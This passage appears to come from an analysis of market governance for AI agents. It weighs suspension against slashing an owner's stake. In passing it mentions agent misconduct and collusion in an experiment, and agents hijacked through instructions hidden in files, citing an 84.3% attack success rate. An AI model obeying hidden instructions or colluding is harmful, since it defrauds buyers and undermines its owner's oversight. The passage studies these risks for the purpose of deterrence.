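Many agents keep no memory between tasks. As Johnson points out, an agent sanctioned in one round may know nothing about it in the next, so the system has to enforce the restriction itself. Suspending such an agent contains it, but can deter misconduct only through an owner who reads the warnings. Johnson's protocol notifies the owner at the higher levels so that a person can pause and repair the agent.

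The collusion experiment in *Institutional AI* suggests that agents can respond to penalties they can see. But an agent that adjusts its behaviour during one simulation may not keep the change in its next job, which it starts without that experience. An owner could include the agent's record and the current penalties in its instructions for every job, though nobody has shown how much this would help.

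The stake calculation therefore mainly concerns owners, who supply the money and decide whether to run the agent again. A stake works best against an owner who chooses to cheat, and less well when an outsider takes control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a file. Ruan cites a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. Newer models may resist such attacks better, but the attacker still loses nothing when the market slashes the owner's stake.

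Slashing an owner's stake after their agent is hijacked may push them to buy better protection. If they had already taken every reasonable precaution, slashing only moves the loss from the buyer to the owner, who is also a victim, although somebody has to bear it. A suspension makes more sense as the first response, because it stops the hijacked agent at once and the forum can lift it when the owner has fixed the problem.
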